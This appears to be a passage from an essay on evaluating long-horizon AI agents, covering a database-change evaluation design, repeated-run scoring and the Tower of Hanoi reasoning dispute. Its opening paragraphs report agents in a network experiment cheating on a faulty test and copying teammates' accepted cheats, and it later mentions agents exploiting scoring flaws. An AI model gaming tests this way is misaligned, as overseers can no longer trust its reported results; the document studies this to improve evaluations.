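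Not all of this cheating was copying. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents that weren't planted, so most of the agents that cheated in the first round had probably not seen a cheat. They may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the file was empty. The spread also depended heavily on the task. The network experiments used two programming problems, and on the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

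A test of single agents would miss most of this even if it measured their behaviour perfectly. If 16 agents each independently have a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 69%. Once the automatic check accepts that cheat, 94% of the agents that see it will cheat in the next round. On these figures, about two thirds of all agents would be cheating by the second round, nearly ten times the rate in the single-agent test.

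Single-agent tests can also rank models in the wrong order. With no accepted cheat in the file, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 17%. One accepted cheat raised those figures to 86% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. How readily a model copies cheats is therefore separate from how often it cheats alone, and an evaluator has to show each model a teammate's cheat to measure it. The cheat should come from a real agent, since agents in one experiment copied real agents' cheats in 48 of 84 cases but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

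Copying also undermines voting. MAKER's agents never see each other's answers, which keeps their mistakes mostly independent. If 16 agents voted after reading the same accepted cheat, about 15 of them would vote for it.

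## How to build an evaluation that varies depth

To find out whether an AI system fails at long tasks because they are long, an evaluator has to vary depth and hold everything else as steady as possible. Suppose the system is an agent that maintains a tool-hire company's database, which has about 20 tables covering customers, tools, bookings and so on. The agent receives a series of requests, such as letting one booking cover several tools. For each request, it has to alter the tables, move the existing data into the new structure and correct any queries that no longer work. It makes each change to the database as the previous change left it.

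### The depth variable

The number of actions an agent takes can be a misleading measure of task length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes that made only two outside changes, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. An evaluator who sorted runs by number of actions would therefore classify many troubled runs as long and conclude that long tasks fail more often, even if length had no effect.

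The evaluator should fix the depth before the run starts. For the database agent, depth can be the number of requested changes, set at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Doubling covers a wide range with only six levels. The number of rows in the tables is a separate variable, because an agent could handle many changes to a small database and still write queries that are too slow for a large one. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) has separate controls for the number of hidden slots the agent has to fill, from 1 to 17, and the number of decoys. Scores fell as either number rose.

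Thirty-two requests make a deep task only if the later ones depend on the earlier ones. To check this, the evaluator can remove one change, such as the third, from a reference solution (a correct set of changes for the whole series) and rerun the tests for the later changes. If they all still pass, the third change makes the task longer but not deeper. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for computer-generated tasks. Its generator writes each segment's tests to fail if the segment's key step is missing, then replays the reference solution in a fresh environment to confirm that the task can be done.

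### Keeping the steps equally hard

If the thirtieth change is harder than the third, success will fall with depth even when no failures compound. SlopCodeBench has this weakness, since its later features may be harder to build.

One remedy is to draw all the changes from the same pool. The database evaluation could use four kinds of change: adding a field, splitting a table, merging two tables and correcting faulty records. Each block of four requests contains one of each kind, in random order. The merges offset the splits, so the database stays about the same size and the agent has no more tables to read at change 30 than at change 3.

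The evaluator can test whether the agent's earlier mistakes cause its later failures by running the series a second time and replacing the agent's database with the correct one after every change. In these reset runs, the agent never inherits its own mistakes. If it still succeeds less often at change 30 than at change 3, the later changes are harder in themselves, or the growing conversation history is hurting its performance. If its accuracy stays level in the reset runs but falls in the ordinary ones, the decline comes from building on its own earlier work.

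How many runs an evaluation needs depends on when the agent sees the requests. If they arrive one at a time and the agent doesn't know how many will follow, the first eight changes of a 32-change run are identical to an 8-change run, so a single long run gives a result for every depth up to 32. If the agent receives the whole list at the start, a longer list may cause extra mistakes even in the changes it shares with a shorter one, as it did in Zhao's arithmetic experiments. The evaluator then has to run the short and long versions separately and score both at the point where the short one ends.

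### What to score

The evaluator saves a copy of the database after changes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, then runs the tests for the newest change and every earlier one on each copy. Splitting the bookings table may work and still break a report that the agent wrote ten changes earlier. Scoring the new and old tests separately distinguishes a feature that never worked from one that a later change broke.

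Some old tests will become invalid as the requirements change. For example, a test that expects a booking to cover exactly one tool is wrong once a booking can cover several. Running all the old tests on the reference solution identifies the invalid ones, since a correct solution should fail only tests that no longer apply.

Carrying tests forward takes little compute. With ten tests per change, running only the new tests after each change takes 320 test runs over a series of 32 changes. Running all the tests so far after each change takes 10 × (1 + 2 + ... + 32), or 5,280 runs, which a computer can finish in far less time than the agent takes to make one change.

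None of these tests would catch a slow query that returns the right rows. To catch one, the evaluator fills each saved copy with 1,000, 10,000 and then 100,000 bookings and counts how many rows each query reads. Suppose a query for one customer's bookings reads 12 rows in the reference solution at every size, but 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 in the agent's version. The agent's query evidently reads the whole table, which the evaluator can already see at 1,000 bookings. The bookings should include unusual cases, such as one customer with thousands of bookings, because a typical mix may never trigger the fault.

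It also helps to record how many tokens the agent uses for each change. If the agent needs four times as many tokens for change 32 as for change 8, the work is getting harder, even if every test still passes.

### How many runs

Suppose the evaluator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails at most 10% of 32-change tasks. By the rule of three, this takes about 30 full-length runs without a failure, or 960 changes in all. (The exact figure is 29 runs.)

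Testing single changes might seem more economical. But for the whole series to fail at most 10% of the time, each change can fail at most about 10%/32, or 0.3%, of the time. Ruling out a higher rate takes 3/0.003125 tests without a failure, which is also 960. For a task of N steps, the calculation is

3 / (0.1/N) = 30N

and 30 full-length runs also contain 30N steps. If every step has the same independent chance of failing, the probability of a clean record depends only on the total number of steps, and it makes no difference how the evaluator groups them.

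Short tests therefore save no trials, and the 960 separate changes are evidence about the long task only if a change is as likely to succeed in the middle of a series as on its own. Thirty full-length runs don't need that assumption, as long as they are independent of one another and resemble the real work. If accuracy drops sharply after change 20, the full-length runs will probably reveal it, but tests of single changes can't.

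Short tests have practical advantages. They are easier to write and grade, their failures are easier to trace to a cause, and all 960 can run at once, whereas the changes in a series have to happen in order. They may also cost less. If an agent rereads its whole history at every change, and each change adds the same amount of text, the agent reads 1 + 2 + ... + 32 = 528 portions of text in a series of 32 changes. It reads only 32 portions, about a sixteenth as much, if the 32 changes are separate tests.

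Even an agent that meets the target will often fail at least one run. One with a true failure rate of 5% has only a 23% chance of completing 29 runs without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the required number of runs to 46. The runs should also use different series of changes, because thirty successes on the same series are little evidence that the agent can complete another.

### Repeated runs and reworded tasks

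The evaluator should run each series several times and report pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, alongside the average. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, shows how much this can change a score. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, layouts or details. Every model answered each question six times. A model's strictest score is the probability that it gets all 16 attempts at a family right, four at each question.

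| Model | One attempt | Same question four times | Four questions, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 86% on the strictest score, which required all 16 answers to be right. The differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29 points behind on the strictest score.

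The drop is smaller than p^n predicts. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would succeed 16 times in a row about 61% of the time. The leading models did better because their failures tended to repeat on the same few questions.

For most of these models, repeating a question lowered the score much less than asking its variants did. Failing one question in a family was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. When one of the 12 best models had any failure in a family, it usually still answered three of the four questions correctly every time. Someone testing the database agent should therefore spend part of the budget on variants of each series, with renamed tables or reworded requests. A program can generate these variants, and they reveal failures that repeating the original would miss.

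Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the scores don't represent everyday use. People answered only 91% of the original questions correctly, and nobody measured how often they would get 16 in a row. The benchmark measures consistency rather than depth, because its questions don't build on one another. But a longer job made up of such tasks succeeds only if every task does, and the single-attempt score overstates how often that will happen.

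### Failures that the test itself causes

A model can fail a run without giving a wrong answer, for example by refusing the task or reaching its output limit. These cases made up about 5% of the failures in *Humanity's First Exam*, but they weren't evenly spread. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its output limit in 2% of runs, which affected 15% of the families. Longer tasks give these interruptions more chances to occur, so an evaluator who doesn't record why each run ended may mistake an interruption for a loss of ability.

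*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), led to a dispute over this kind of mistake. The researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Towers of Hanoi. The models did well on small puzzles but got almost no correct answers beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to reason less, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. Giving them the solution method didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning had a fundamental limit.

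Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he credits mostly to Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the test. The models had to write out every move, and the number of moves roughly doubles with each extra disk. At about ten tokens per move, the final answers alone would need this much space:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
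| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 13 or more disks, a correct answer doesn't fit within 64,000 tokens, so a failure there shows nothing about reasoning. But the collapse came at around eight disks, where the list of moves takes up only 4% of that limit. Lawsen's first version explained the collapse by putting the limit at six or seven disks, but readers pointed out that it wrongly assumed models repeat the whole list at every step. His revised explanation is that models stop before they reach the token limit, as in one output that included the line "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

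But stopping early can't be the main cause. A model that stops early leaves a list that is correct up to that point, but these models made wrong moves. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. They also removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached that limit, so running out of tokens wasn't the main problem there either.

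Lawsen's other objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles can't be solved, was decisive. In this puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Apple's test included such puzzles and marked every answer to them as a failure. The later version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. According to that version, the models already did badly with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

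*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. The model reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because, with four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time, so the solution repeats one simple rule. Five pairs and three seats leave very few ways to cross, and each one needs careful planning. A graph of success against the number of pairs would show the model getting worse and then better, and the number of moves wouldn't explain why.

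The Tower of Hanoi failures persisted in this study even though the model no longer had to write long answers. The researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position the model had reached, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at about eight disks and above. They ran each size only ten times, which is enough to show that performance collapses but not to determine exactly how many disks it takes.

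The cause of the Hanoi collapse is harder to identify, but a fixed error rate per move doesn't fit the original results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If it solved 95% of those puzzles, the same error rate would let it solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves (0.95^(255/31)). But nearly all the solutions it considered for eight or more disks were wrong. An error by move 40 should also have been rare at that rate. The larger puzzles seem to have been harder from the start, so adding disks changed both the number of moves and the difficulty of each one.

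*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) avoids this by always using ten disks and varying how many of the opening moves the model has to give. It also labels the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution doesn't help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, in a pattern consistent with small random errors accumulating. Other causes are possible, but the design is much better than Apple's for studying depth because every task begins with the same steps.

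Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, although he ran too few trials for a firm result. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out. Apple found that supplying the method made no difference, which suggests that the models' problem was carrying it out. The MAKER system later made over a million correct Hanoi moves with a small model by supplying the strategy, asking for one move at a time and choosing each move by vote. The decline with depth was therefore real, but it depended on how the models had to do the work.

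*LEAD* (2026) tests that difference by supplying the solution strategy and comparing a model that works through the moves in one long context with a model that sees only the current position and gives one move. The reset runs of the database agent serve a similar purpose. Before attributing a failure to depth, the evaluator should also check that the reference solution passes at every depth and that the token and time limits are ample at the deepest level.

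### What long tasks cost to write and grade

A program can generate the database requests from templates and test the results automatically. Realistic long tasks are much more expensive, especially if the evaluator measures their length by how long they take a person. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to do its tasks. At that rate, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month. Timing one person on each of the 29 different tasks needed to bound the failure rate at 10% would cost at least $232,000, before any AI system had attempted them.

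An evaluation with too few long tasks gives unstable results. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used for its original estimates took people eight hours or less.

A METR evaluation runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. METR estimates that these should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. The software that runs the tasks breaks down, and some tasks need repairs. Staff also have to check whether the agent had a large enough token budget and whether it exploited flaws in the scoring. Programs flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. The database evaluation would need the same precautions, and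 its tests should be kept where the agent can't read or edit them.

AI systems can't yet take over the design work. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Filling in a template for a database change is far easier than designing an evaluation, so one that takes little work to build can still have many deep tasks if its author accepts that they are artificial. A company could make the tasks more realistic by replaying changes from the history of its own database, provided that the agent's model hasn't seen them in training.

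### Reporting the curve

Suppose the evaluator prepares 40 series of 32 changes and runs each one three times, which makes 120 ordinary runs. Each series also gets one reset run, in which every change starts from a correct database, for a total of 1,280 such changes. The agent gets 26 of those wrong, so its step accuracy is 98%, and it shows no sign of declining from early changes to late ones. The table compares that result with the ordinary runs. All the figures are invented.

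| Number of changes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that pass all new and old tests | 98% | 96% | 91% | 80% | 58% | 21% |
| Expected from the reset runs (0.98^n) | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 52% |
| Series that pass in all three runs | 95% | 90% | 83% | 65% | 35% | 8% |
| Runs with a query that reads over ten times the necessary rows | 0% | 1% | 3% | 8% | 19% | 40% |

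Up to four changes, the agent does about as well as the reset runs predict, and an evaluator who stopped there would expect it to complete 32 changes about half the time. It does so in 21% of runs. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for the error rate per change in the reset runs is about 1.3% to 3.0%, which implies 38% to 65% success over 32 changes. Even if the three runs of each series always had the same outcome, leaving only 40 independent results, the interval for the ordinary runs would reach no higher than about 33%. The agent's own earlier work is making later changes harder. At eight changes the gap is only 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance with this many runs.

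A correctness test would miss the problem in the last row. By change 32, two in five runs contain a query that does a lot of unnecessary work, and some of these runs pass every other test.

The success rate falls to 50% at about 19 changes. This figure is convenient, but alone it doesn't show the shape of the decline. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots beside METR's time horizons for a similar reason. Here the whole curve fits in one row of a table, and it should be reported with the number of series and runs, the token limits, and the share of runs that ended without an answer.

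The curve should also stop at 32 changes, where the measurements end. If the evaluator extends the database curve to 64 changes, the extension should look different from the measured part, and the caption should give the assumption behind it. Someone who needs to know whether the agent can make 64 changes can generate 32 more requests for each series and run them.
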